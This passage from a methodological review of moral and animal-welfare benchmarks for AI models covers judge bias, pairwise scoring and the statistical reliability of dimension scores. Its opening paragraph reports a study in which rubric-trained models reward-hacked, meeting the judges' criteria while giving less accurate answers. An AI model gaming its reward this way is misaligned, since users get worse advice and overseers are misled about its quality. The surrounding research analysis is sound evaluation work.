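Even so, a model can learn to mention the right things without giving better advice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to meet pass-or-fail criteria on medical and scientific questions. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges rating overall quality preferred the original, even when a strong judge had supplied the training signal. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Training on compassion criteria might similarly produce a model that adds a sentence about animal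 suffering to every recipe.

Builders can partly guard against this by including criteria for what an answer should avoid, which make up fewer than one in ten of the criteria in *MoReBench*. They can also split compound criteria into separate ones. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in 36% of the cases where judges wrongly passed an answer, it had met only part of the criterion.

### Choosing the better of two answers

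In pairwise scoring, a judge reads two answers and chooses the better one. Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions. Four judges made every comparison twice in each order. For the 11 systems with complete data, the single-judge ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. The judges mostly agreed about which systems gave better answers, even though they disagreed about how good an answer was.

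Anand also analysed the newer systems alone and found ceilings of 0.954 and 0.974 for the two orders. Anand argues that pairwise scoring beats pointwise scoring by more than the uncertainty in these estimates. This is true when the comparison uses the pointwise results from all nine judges. But with only the six current judges, pointwise ceilings reached 0.929, and the pairwise interval for the newer systems extends down to 0.824, so pairwise scoring may improve little on a good pointwise design.

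The ceiling is also high in large part because the systems varied so widely, with win rates from 10% to 87%. The minimum detectable difference was still 19.1 percentage points with 30 questions and one judge, and 9.8 points with 805 questions. It would be about 9 points even with unlimited questions, according to the formula for the single-judge limit. A pairwise test could easily separate a callous model from a kind one but be unable to rank two similar models.

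Pairwise scoring also introduces position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so subtracting a constant would not remove it. Other judges favour the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order for 908 pairs of summaries, and for 87% of these it chose whichever summary came second. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that the first answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 to 19.2 points, depending on the judge. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results cancels a judge's general preference for one position, but doubles the number of calls.

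Pointwise scoring has a similar problem, because the judge must choose from a list of scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each place. On one set of summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last of five options 31% of the time and the first 12% of the time. The bias remained with only two options, so it can also affect pass-or-fail checks. Averaging over three to five random orders gave most of the possible improvement.

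Pairwise judges also seem easier to sway with style. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) made the losing answer in each pair more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, judges scoring them separately gave equal scores at least 84% of the time, but judges comparing them called a tie at most 7% of the time. The reversals are especially worrying for epistemic humility, since an unduly assertive answer should lose. The study used four open-weight judges, and newer ones may do better.

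Even an unbiased pairwise judge produces a ranking and not a level. The Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn comparisons into scores, gives models A and B strengths a and b and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The predicted results depend only on the differences between the models' strengths, so adding the same number to every strength leaves them unchanged. Ten callous models could therefore produce the same table as ten kind ones, which means pairwise results can't show whether any model is compassionate enough to deploy.

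A builder could add a level by comparing every model with a written answer that just meets the required standard. But *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that rankings against a fixed opponent depend on the choice of opponent. Judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no single opponent gives a neutral comparison. Comparing every model with every other one avoids this choice but takes more comparisons. With each pair judged in both orders, MORU's ten models and 67 English questions would need 6,030 comparisons, against 1,340 with one written answer per question.

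### Forced choices between moral principles

A benchmark can also have the tested model make the choices, which removes the need for a judge. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes AIRiskDilemmas, in which a model chooses between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counts as a win for the values that support it, and Elo ratings, the system used in chess, turn the wins into a ranking of 16 values. Here too, the ranking shows the order of the model's priorities but not how strongly it holds each value.

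Such a ranking means little if the model's choices do not fit any order. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using seven moral principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, care for people's feelings, and care for physical well-being. The model read two one-sentence vignettes, each describing a violation of a different principle, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats, and chose the worse violation. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models. They turned reasoning off and read the probability of each choice from the model's first word.

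They then applied three tests to each set:

- **Weak order.** Some ranking of the principles exists such that the model chooses the higher-ranked violation at least half the time in every pair.
- **Decisive order.** The same holds with a probability of at least 90%.
- **Mixture of orders.** The model could be drawing at random from several consistent rankings. A model that always puts x above y and y above z, but is undecided between x and z, fails this test, because every ranking that fits the first two choices also puts x above z.

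| Model | Weak order (of 12 sets) | Decisive order | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The choices are far from random, since 60% of the sets formed a consistent order and random choices would do so only 0.24% of the time. But much of the order depended on which situation came first. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, swapping the two situations changed the ranking or how the choices violated it. At the fifth level of severity, the swap almost exactly reversed Gemini's ranking, moving physical harm from worst to least bad and disloyalty from least bad to worst. A set of choices can therefore pass the weak test largely because of position bias.

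Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, with physical harm ranked first and disloyalty last. They call this order an artifact. The averaged rankings for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the rankings from their separate sets, although GPT-5.2 produced its averaged ranking at one level of severity.

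"Artifact" may be too strong a word. A universe score is an average by definition, and averaging over both orders is the standard way to cancel position bias. But an average ranking can correctly describe a model's overall tendency and still predict its next choice poorly. A benchmark that publishes such a ranking should also report how often swapping the order changes the model's choice.

The test is limited because models often reach different conclusions when they can reason before answering. The vignettes at each level also differed in severity by up to about one point out of five, so a ranking may partly reflect how severe each vignette was. These differences affect how to interpret the rankings, but not the finding that they changed with presentation.

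### Choosing questions that separate models

The other way to get more from each observation is to select the questions. Anand wrote 71 candidates, including requests with false premises and tasks with several constraints, and had one judge score five systems' answers to each. Anand kept the 38 questions that produced large enough differences between the systems, and used 30 of them in the main study, with different judges. The table compares the variance components of these 30 questions with those of MT-Bench under the same generic scoring. The model×judge figures are calculated from the published ceilings.

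| Component | MT-Bench | Selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between systems | 0.044 | 0.456 |
| Model×question | 0.286 | 0.474 |
| Model×judge | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Model×question×judge | 0.267 | 0.683 |

Real differences between systems grew about tenfold, but the interactions grew too, because questions that separate systems also tend to rank them in different orders and give judges more to disagree about. The selection still raised reliability with one judge and 30 questions from 0.463 to 0.695, though Arena-Hard reached 0.737 without it.

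The benefit of selecting questions may also disappear for the comparisons that matter most, those between current frontier models. Among ten such models, real differences made up only 1.9% of the variance on the selected questions. Builders who want to rank recent models should therefore select questions by testing them on recent models.

Selection also changes what a moral benchmark's score means. If a share p of models passes a question, the variance between models on that question is p·(1 − p), which is greatest when half pass and zero when all do. Selection would therefore discard a request for help poisoning a neighbour's dog if every current model refused it. The question is useless for ranking those models but may be essential to a minimum standard, because a future model could fail it. Removing easy questions also lowers every model's average, so a score of 60% on the selected set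 is a poor measure of how often a model behaves well in general. A benchmark that both ranks models and sets a minimum standard needs a separate, unselected set of questions for its pass mark.

Selection can also favour the wrong questions. For example, a purely statistical filter would tend to keep ANIMA's Tibetan and Icelandic questions if models with a weak command of those languages did badly on them. Someone has to read the answers to find out whether a question separates models by their concern for animals or by their command of the language.

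## When a score for a single dimension can be trusted

Developers can often learn more from a benchmark's dimension scores than from its total. Scores showing that a model is compassionate but overconfident suggest what to change, which a total of 74 does not. But each dimension score uses only part of the data behind the total, so dimension scores can be mostly noise even when the total is reliable.

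### How many checks a dimension has

ANIMA's question about a caged pet bird has three criterion checks: whether the answer considers the bird's interests, whether it gives evidence that birds may be sentient, and whether it suggests inexpensive ways to improve the bird's life. According to *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA*, the original 26 questions have 92 checks in total, or about seven for each of the 13 dimensions.

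Some dimensions probably have fewer checks than average. Lu, Luong and Chen (2026) reuse the 13 dimensions in *MANTA* to score longer conversations about animals, and note that novel entity precaution applies only to scenarios about beings whose sentience is uncertain. If ANIMA's newer questions involve as many checks each as the old ones, the expansion to 114 questions raised the average to about 31 checks per dimension. But the expansion mainly added other languages, and the original English questions still supply only about seven checks per dimension.

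Inspect Evals does not list how many of MORU's 67 questions test each dimension, but readers can estimate this from the published scores. Each model gets 18 verdicts per question, because two judges score three repeats in each of three languages. The five models' scores for intellectual humility are 0.333, 0.370 (three times) and 0.426. These match 18, 20 and 23 passes out of 54, so the dimension probably has three questions. The same method gives four questions for value trade-offs, five or six for each of four other dimensions, and about 30 for epistemic humility.

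### Reliability with seven checks

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how reliable a score based on so few checks is. Suppose that ANIMA's total has a reliability of 0.80 with 26 questions, and that one check is as informative about its dimension as one whole question is about the total. A score based on seven checks would then have a reliability of about 0.52, and one based on two checks about 0.24. Each dimension would need about 26 checks to reach 0.80, or about 338 across all 13 dimensions.

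The second assumption is generous, because a question's score averages three or four checks. If the 92 checks were independent, equally informative measures of a single trait, a score based on seven of them would have a reliability of only 0.23.

| Checks on the dimension | Reliability if one check is worth a whole question | Reliability if one check is worth 1/92 of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
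| 7 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 26 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 92 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The true figure probably lies between the two columns. An unusually good or bad answer affects every check made on it, so the 92 checks carry less information than 92 independent ones would.

Both columns also assume that models differ as much on the dimension as on the total, which can't be true for every dimension. In results that Inspect Evals publishes for four models, scores range only from 0.921 to 0.960 for prejudice avoidance, but from 0.250 to 0.475 for novel entity precaution. If every model does well on a dimension, there is little real variation to measure, and the score for that dimension may be far less reliable than the table suggests.

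The formula can also be too pessimistic when a benchmark has only one judge, because the number of questions does not affect the error from that judge's preferences for particular models. If those preferences caused two-fifths of the error in the total score, reliability with seven questions would fall to 0.60 instead of 0.52.

### Differences between two dimensions

People often use a profile of dimension scores to compare a model's dimensions with one another, as when they call it more compassionate than humble. This kind of claim needs much more data. If two dimensions have equally spread scores and independent errors, then

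reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

where the correlation is between models' observed scores on the two dimensions. With a reliability of 0.52 for each dimension and a correlation of 0.4, the result is (0.52 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.2. Subtracting one score from the other removes whatever the two dimensions have in common, which is mostly real, and leaves the errors of both.

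Suppose models typically score the same on compassion and humility, but one model scores 20 points lower on humility. If that difference has a reliability of 0.2, the best estimate of the real difference is only 4 points.

Adding checks to each dimension makes the difference between two dimension scores more reliable, but by less than one might expect, because reducing measurement error also raises the observed correlation between the dimensions. In this example, an observed correlation of 0.4 implies a correlation of 0.77 between the models' universe scores. If each dimension had 26 checks and a reliability of 0.80, the observed correlation would be about 0.62, and the difference would have a reliability of 0.48. Raising the reliability of the difference to 0.80 would take about 113 checks on each dimension, even under the generous assumption about how much each check contributes.

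### Haberman's test

Test publishers face the same problem when they report separate scores for parts of an exam. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2008), the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed reporting a subscore only if it predicts a person's true subscore better than the total does. For a moral benchmark, the condition is

reliability of the dimension score > r² × reliability of the total

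where r is the correlation between models' true scores on the dimension and their true totals. The left side is the share of real variation on the dimension that the dimension score can predict. The right side is the share that the total can predict.

With reliabilities of 0.52 for the dimension and 0.80 for the total, the dimension score is worth reporting only if r is below 0.81. With two checks, r would have to be below 0.54. If compassionate models also tend to be fair and humble, a seven-check compassion score may measure a model's compassion less accurately than its total score does. Sandip Sinharay later applied the test to real and simulated exams and found that subscores rarely added anything unless they had about 20 questions and measured clearly different skills.

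A dimension score can fail the test and still measure something real. The usual remedy is to publish a weighted average of the dimension score and the total, which often predicts the true dimension score better than either does alone. The weight on the dimension score increases with its reliability.

Builders of AI benchmarks will struggle to apply the test because they have so few models. An exam may have thousands of candidates, but MORU's published results cover ten models. Even the 42 systems in Anand's study were too few for a good estimate of how much systems differ. Small samples also make correlations between dimensions imprecise. A correlation of 0.80 across ten models has a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95, even before allowing for measurement error, so it cannot show whether r is above or below 0.81.

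### Errors that dimensions share

The formulas for differences and for Haberman's test assume that errors on one dimension are unrelated to errors on another. Multivariate generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues included in their 1972 book, drops this assumption. It treats dimensions as fixed, because a benchmark builder who reports compassion, fairness and humility wants to measure exactly those traits. Each dimension has its own universe score and variance components, and each source of variation also has a covariance, which measures how much it moves scores on two dimensions together. The model covariance shows whether models that are really more compassionate are also really humbler, while the model×question covariance shows whether a model that does unusually well on one question gets higher scores on both dimensions.

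If each dimension has its own questions, the model×question covariance between dimensions is zero. ANIMA's dimensions share questions, so a lucky answer to the question about the farmer with aphids can raise the scores for harm minimization, actionability and contextual welfare salience at once.

Shared errors affect averages and differences in opposite ways:

error variance of A + B = error variance of A + error variance of B + 2 × error covariance

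error variance of A − B = error variance of A + error variance of B − 2 × error covariance

The table applies this to the earlier example of two dimensions with a reliability of 0.52 each and an observed correlation of 0.4.

| Quantity | Independent errors | Errors correlated at one-third |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between universe scores | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Reliability of the two dimensions' average | 0.66 | 0.54 |
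| Reliability of their difference | 0.20 | 0.47 |

An analyst who wrongly assumes that the errors are independent would overestimate the reliability of the total and underestimate the reliability of the difference. The traits would also seem more alike than they are, because shared errors cause part of the correlation between the scores.

One likely source of shared error is the halo effect, in which an overall impression of someone influences ratings of their separate traits. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be accurate.

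An AI judge's formatting preferences could have a similar effect. Lu and colleagues had judges score pairs of answers that made the same points, one in plain language and one in a more abstract, structured style. On moral and other non-factual questions, the judges scored the structured versions higher by 0.47 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while on factual questions the difference was at most 0.13. A judge with this preference could raise a well-formatted answer's score on every dimension. Lu and colleagues report that giving the judge a fixed list of explicit criteria eliminated the bias, but their reported reduction of 0.27 is smaller than any of the gaps on non-factual questions.

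MANTA and MORU both have the judge assess each dimension separately, which should keep one verdict from directly influencing the next. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) show in *MoVa* that such influence can be strong. They asked AI models which of five moral concerns, such as care or authority, a text involved. On Reddit comments, asking about all five at once gave much better results than asking about each separately. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed labels and false alarms, rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. The model did about as well as it had with all five together when it labelled one concern at a time but could see labels for the other four.

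The extra information helped because moral concerns often occur together in real texts. But a judge that relies on its other verdicts can also carry a mistake from one dimension to the next. Separate verdicts therefore seem safer for a benchmark that compares dimensions, even if they are somewhat less accurate. They don't remove a halo effect that comes from the answer itself, because the judge reads the same answer each time. If a benchmark has only one judge, that judge's bias toward a model's style will also look like a real link between the traits.

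Errors on two dimensions can also go in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues found that their judge sometimes treated firm moral conviction about animals as overconfidence, so the same sentence could raise a model's score for moral consideration and lower its score for epistemic humility. This makes the difference between the two scores less reliable, and could make a model with strong convictions appear to lack humility.

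### ANIMA's dimension results

ANIMA's published dimension scores for four models have no standard errors. Inspect Evals produced them with a separate validation set that is more comprehensive than the public one, so each dimension may have had more checks. The table shows the totals and six of the dimensions.

| Score | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok-4-Fast | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
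| Total | 0.639 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.782 |
| Actionability | 0.750 | 0.614 | 0.724 | 0.877 |
| Harm minimization | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.915 |
| Scope sensitivity | 0.443 | 0.414 | 0.641 | 0.614 |
| Evidence-based capacity attribution | 0.195 | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.338 |
| Prejudice avoidance | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.921 | 0.960 |
| Control questions | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.971 |

Four models form six pairs, so 13 dimensions allow 78 comparisons. If the models were equally good on every dimension, about four of these would still be significant at the 5% level.

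If the gap between two models on any one dimension varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.40, the minimum detectable difference with seven questions is about 30 points. Seawell and colleagues' comparison implied a standard deviation of a little under 0.30 for whole ANIMA questions. The value assumed here is higher because single checks should vary more than averages of several.

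The largest of the 78 gaps is 26 points, between GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on actionability. ANIMA could detect this gap if at least nine of its questions test actionability, and such a broad dimension plausibly has that many. Detecting the 25-point gap between the same models on harm minimization would require at least eleven questions on that dimension. On prejudice avoidance and the control questions, no two models differ by more than 4 points, and ANIMA has far too few questions to confirm differences that small.

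GPT-5 Mini's lead over Grok-4-Fast on evidence-based capacity attribution may come down to a single verdict. Their scores of 0.338 and 0.325 match 27 and 26 passes out of 80, the total if eight questions were asked ten times each. The other score, 0.125, also fits this total, at 10 passes. GPT-5 Mini had the highest score on 11 of the 13 dimensions, which supports its having done better overall but is little evidence of where its particular strengths lie.

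Brazilek and Tidmarsh draw conclusions about training methods from dimension scores. They trained one copy of Llama on documents favourable to animals and another on questions and answers with a similar message, then gave both some general training. The document-trained copy scored higher overall, 47.9% against 41.7%. They report that it was better at cautious impact consideration, scope sensitivity and epistemic humility, and slightly worse at trade-off transparency, contextual welfare salience and harm minimization. They take this as a sign that documents help most in moral areas where memorization is less useful.

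Chance could easily have produced this pattern. Suppose the document-trained copy's real advantage was 6 points on every dimension except the control questions, which both copies answered perfectly. With seven questions per dimension and the same standard deviation of 0.40, the measured gap on each dimension would have a standard error of 15 points. The choice of questions alone would put the document-trained copy behind on about four of the 12 remaining dimensions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that it was behind on three, and they give no significance test for any of them.

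Brazilek and Tidmarsh do report a test for actionability in another experiment. A copy of Llama trained on animal welfare documents scored 11 points higher overall than one trained on documents about urban density, but lower on actionability (p = 0.005). They suggest that compassion may conflict with practical advice, because a compassionate model might avoid engaging with requests that could harm animals. This is plausible and worth testing. But even if the two copies did not differ on any dimension, 13 independent tests would have about a 6% chance of producing at least one p-value this low. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.004. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

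### MORU's dimension results

MORU's published results highlight four large gaps between GPT-5.2, which had the highest total, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest. The table compares each gap with the minimum detectable difference, which again assumes a standard deviation of 0.40 and uses question counts inferred from the published decimals. The last column applies a Bonferroni correction for MORU's 16 dimensions. All scores and differences are in percentage points.

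| Dimension | Questions | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gap | Detectable difference | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off transparency | 25 | 94 | 68 | 26 | 16 | 24 |
| Cautious impact consideration | 12 | 93 | 68 | 25 | 23 | 34 |
| Actionability | 19 | 99 | 76 | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| Epistemic humility | 30 | 89 | 68 | 21 | 14 | 22 |

Each gap would be detectable on its own, but only the gap for trade-off transparency remains detectable after the correction, with epistemic humility falling just short. A reader who searches the whole table for interesting gaps needs a stricter correction, because ten models and 16 dimensions allow 720 comparisons. None of the four gaps would remain detectable after correcting for that many. The real uncertainty is probably even larger, because about half the questions share the story about Europa.

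GPT-5.2 also led by 16.8 points in the total score. Its leads on these four dimensions were only 4 to 9 points larger, which is close to or below the standard error of each lead. The results therefore support the claim that GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MORU overall, but provide little evidence that its advantage is concentrated in these dimensions.

Most smaller gaps are impossible to assess. Intellectual humility has only three questions, so the minimum detectable difference is about 45 points, and the five models in Inspect Evals' table all score within 10 points of one another. Power-seeking detection has six questions, on which GPT-5 Mini scored 0.778 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.361. That 42-point gap exceeds the uncorrected threshold of 32 points, but correcting for all 160 comparisons in the table would raise the threshold to 59. The gap is large enough to justify writing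 more questions about power-seeking before anyone draws a conclusion.

The two humility dimensions show how a score based on few questions can mislead. Both concern acknowledging uncertainty and avoiding overconfidence, but intellectual humility focuses on how AI systems in general should behave. All five models scored between 0.70 and 0.89 on epistemic humility and between 0.33 and 0.43 on intellectual humility. Someone who saw only the intellectual humility scores would conclude that current models lack humility. But models may be humble in practice without endorsing humility as a principle for AI, or the three questions on intellectual humility may be unusually hard or their criteria unusually strict.

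### Small groups of questions and overlapping dimensions

Some researchers withhold results for small groups of questions. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, compared the moral priorities of 12 AI models with those of 35 people. They used a Q-sort, in which each participant arranges the same statements from most to least important and can place only a fixed number at each level. Participants sorted 140 statements into nine levels, with room for eight at the top and 28 in the middle. The researchers then measured how closely each model's arrangement matched the structure of the human ones, both overall and within particular groups of values.

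They hide the results for any group with fewer than eight statements because correlations within such small groups are unstable. Their 140 statements cover 19 values, an average of about 7.4 each, so many values probably fall below the cutoff. In their main results, they combine the 19 values into four broad regions, such as openness to change. Combining similar dimensions is often the easiest way to make a profile more reliable, although it loses detail.

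Eight statements are still not many. Under the more generous assumption used for ANIMA, eight checks would have a reliability of about 0.55. Zheng and colleagues also found that wording can change a whole profile. When they paraphrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average priorities under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at a temperature of 0 and 0.30 at 0.7. Repeats with the same wording correlated at about 0.47, so chance variation between repeats doesn't fully explain the change. This was a small check with one model and three repeats per wording, but it is a reason to test profiles under several wordings before publishing them.

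Even with enough questions, a dimension can be hard to separate from similar ones. Chen and colleagues had an AI model label the items in three psychological questionnaires on morals and values. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures ten values, the model judged 17 of the 40 items relevant to two or three values. One item, about being curious and interested in things, was meant to measure self-direction, but the model also connected it with stimulation. The model found such overlap in 12 of 42 items in a questionnaire with seven dimensions and 4 of 30 in one with five. Chen and colleagues suggest that writing distinct items gets harder as the number of dimensions grows.

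These results show which values an AI model finds in the wording of an item. Showing that people's answers depend on both values would require analyzing the answers. But the concern applies to ANIMA and MORU, which have 13 and 16 dimensions. ANIMA's harm minimization dimension measures whether an answer offers alternatives that reduce harm at little cost, and its actionability dimension measures whether the recommendations for reducing harm are realistic. Advising the farmer with aphids to spray in the evening, when fewer bees are flying, could satisfy both. Such overlap raises the correlation between dimensions, which makes the difference between their scores less reliable and each dimension less likely to pass Haberman's test.

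### Profiles as a guide to diagnosis

The developers of these benchmarks generally present dimension scores as a way to find problems. Sentient Futures shows ANIMA's results on radar plots, which draw each model's profile as a shape with one corner per dimension. It hopes AI companies will use the plots to find weak dimensions and run experiments to improve them. It does not treat a perfect score on every dimension as the ideal, because some dimensions conflict. Lu and colleagues also consider dimension scores more informative than averages. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating their results as a "diagnostic map" because a good overall match can hide large mismatches in one region.

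This is a reasonable reply, because a diagnosis needs less certainty than a ranking. If a low score leads a developer to read 20 answers and find nothing wrong, the developer has lost an hour. A false published claim that one company's model lacks humility can do more damage.

A diagnosis is most convincing when several models and benchmarks show the same weakness. Evidence-based capacity attribution was the lowest dimension for all four models in ANIMA's table and one of the two lowest for four of the five models in MORU's. In MANTA, it averaged 0.35 in a five-question run and 0.37 in a 15-question run. The three benchmarks use similar criteria, so these scores may partly reflect a strict standard for citing science, but developers can still learn from them that models rarely support claims about animals' capacities with evidence.

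Reading the judge's explanations can also uncover faults in the scoring. Lu and colleagues found that their judge had given half marks for harm minimization in cases where its explanations described the dimension as irrelevant. A programming error had also mislabeled early results for moral consideration as "Pressure Robustness", another dimension. Averages alone would probably not have exposed either problem.

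A much larger benchmark can support stronger claims about single dimensions. Scale Labs reports that *MoReBench* grades whether an answer avoids harm separately from whether its reasoning is logical, and concludes that models are better at avoiding harm. The benchmark has about 23,000 criteria, so even a dimension with one in twenty of them would have more than 1,000. The number of criteria is then unlikely to be the main source of error, although a judge's biases could still affect how all of them are scored.

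Noisy profiles cause more trouble when developers use them to decide what to train. Suppose a developer picks a model's lowest dimension, trains the model to improve it, and then tests it on new questions. The score will probably rise even if the training did nothing, because the lowest of 13 noisy scores is probably low partly by chance. In the earlier example, where a 20-point difference between two dimensions reflected a real difference of about 4 points, the gap would appear to shrink by about 16 points even if the training had no effect. The developer can avoid this mistake by testing the original model on the same new questions and comparing the two scores.

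## What studies of AI judges show

Every score on a moral benchmark, whether overall or for a single dimension, comes from a judge's verdicts. People who call an AI judge reliable can mean any of four things, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

| Property | How to test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its own verdicts | Have it score the same answers again with the same instructions | It may make the same mistake every time |
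| Agrees with other judges | Have several judges score the same answers | The judges may share a mistake |
| Holds steady under rewording | Reword the scoring instructions and keep the answers | A mistake may survive every wording |
| Matches gold labels or people | Compare its verdicts with ones taken as correct | The labels may be wrong or contested |

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI models for the German public sector, checks how stable each judge's verdicts are separately from how well the judges agree with each other.

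Two statistics appear often in this work. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for the agreement two judges would reach by chance. If each judge passes half of all answers at random, they will agree half the time, so actual agreement on 87.5% of verdicts gives a kappa of 0.75. The correction matters most when nearly every answer passes, as on ANIMA's prejudice avoidance dimension. Two judges who each pass 95% of answers at random will agree on 90.5% of them, so actual agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16.

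The intraclass correlation, used for graded scores, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. A common version counts differences in judges' leniency as error. It resembles the dependability coefficient, but the object of measurement is the answer rather than the model, so it does not show how well a benchmark ranks models. The intraclass correlation has one form for a single rating and another for the average of several, and the second is higher whenever the ratings agree at all.

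### When a coefficient describes the answers

Builders can calculate some reliability coefficients from one judge's verdicts, without gold labels. One is KR-20, which measures internal consistency for pass-or-fail checks and is high when answers that pass one check tend to pass the others. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether KR-20 provides any information about the judge.

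Zhu put together 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten facts, and each answer contained a random selection of them, so the correct verdict on every check was known in advance. Zhu replaced about two-thirds of the missing facts with similar-sounding claims, to stop a judge from going by topic alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers and returned a full set of readable verdicts for 180 of them. It got 4.72% of these verdicts wrong. For example, in one answer about refrigerators, it gave credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned.

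KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free ones, so a perfect judge would also have scored 0.52. The low figure comes from the way Zhu built the answers and doesn't show that the judge was unreliable. The ten checks had an average correlation of 0.098, for which the Spearman–Brown formula gives 10·0.098/(1 + 9·0.098), or 0.52.

The match to two decimal places was partly luck. Random errors at the same rate would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but this judge's errors tended to fall on the same answers, which raised it again. With only 13 questions left in the analysis, it would also have been hard to rule out a real difference of 0.05.

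Zhu's simulations are stronger evidence of this. With the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when all the answers were equally good to 0.68 when they varied widely. In another comparison, judges with error rates of 10% and 20% had almost the same coefficient (about 0.45) because the less accurate judge scored a more varied set of answers. Adding a few callous models to the sample could therefore raise a moral benchmark's internal consistency without any change in the judge.

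The version of the dependability coefficient that accounts for a pass mark has a similar problem. With a pass mark of six facts out of ten, Zhu's judge made the correct pass-or-fail decision for 90% of answers, but the coefficient was 0.52, and it was only 0.54 for error-free verdicts. The coefficient compares squared distances from the pass mark and counts the choice of checks as error, so it does not measure the share of correct decisions.

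Zhu recommends printing every such coefficient next to its value on gold verdicts. If the two are close, the coefficient is weak evidence about the judge. Builders should also report how varied the answers were and how often the judge wrongly passes or wrongly fails a check. Zhu's judge wrongly passed 10.4% of the missing facts and wrongly failed 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a builder would know which lines to rewrite.

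The error rate is probably too low to apply to moral benchmarks, because the answers repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, which made the task close to matching text. A builder also can't generate gold verdicts for compassion by shuffling sentences. But the method would work for some moral criteria. For ANIMA's question about aphids, a builder could write some answers that suggest spraying when fewer bees are flying and some that don't, then check whether the judge detects the difference.

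### Rewording the judge's instructions

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi and colleagues tested how seven judges react to small changes in their instructions. The changes were typing errors, extra line breaks, and synonyms for a few verbs and adjectives. The judges scored summaries, conversations, answers to requests, and images.

Item response theory, which test publishers use to study exam questions, treats each score as evidence of a hidden quality. In the version that Choi and colleagues used, an answer of quality θ gets a score of at least k with

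probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(θ − β_k)))

Here β_k is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of reaching score k, and α is how sharply the judge separates better answers from worse ones. Each wording of the instructions has its own α and β values, but an answer's quality stays the same across wordings. This lets the researchers separate the effect of the wording from differences between answers.

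They then calculated two figures for each judge and criterion. The first measures how much the range of quality behind each score varies between wordings, and they accept up to 10%. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of variation in estimated quality that is not due to estimation error, and they require at least 0.7.

No judge met both standards on every criterion, and doing well on one standard did not imply doing well on the other. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored images, its marginal reliability was between 0.92 and 0.94, but the variation between wordings was at least 100%. It could rank images consistently under any one set of instructions, but a few typing errors in the instructions could change what its scores meant. On text, larger models' scores often varied less with wording. For the fluency of summaries, the variation was 6% for GPT-4o and 60% for GPT-4o-mini.

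Giving judges more detailed instructions and asking them to reason step by step often reduced their variation. GPT-4o's variation on the naturalness of conversations fell from 28% to 1%, but Llama 4 Scout's variation on coherence rose from 33% to 53%. A builder therefore has to test the instructions with the judge that will use them.

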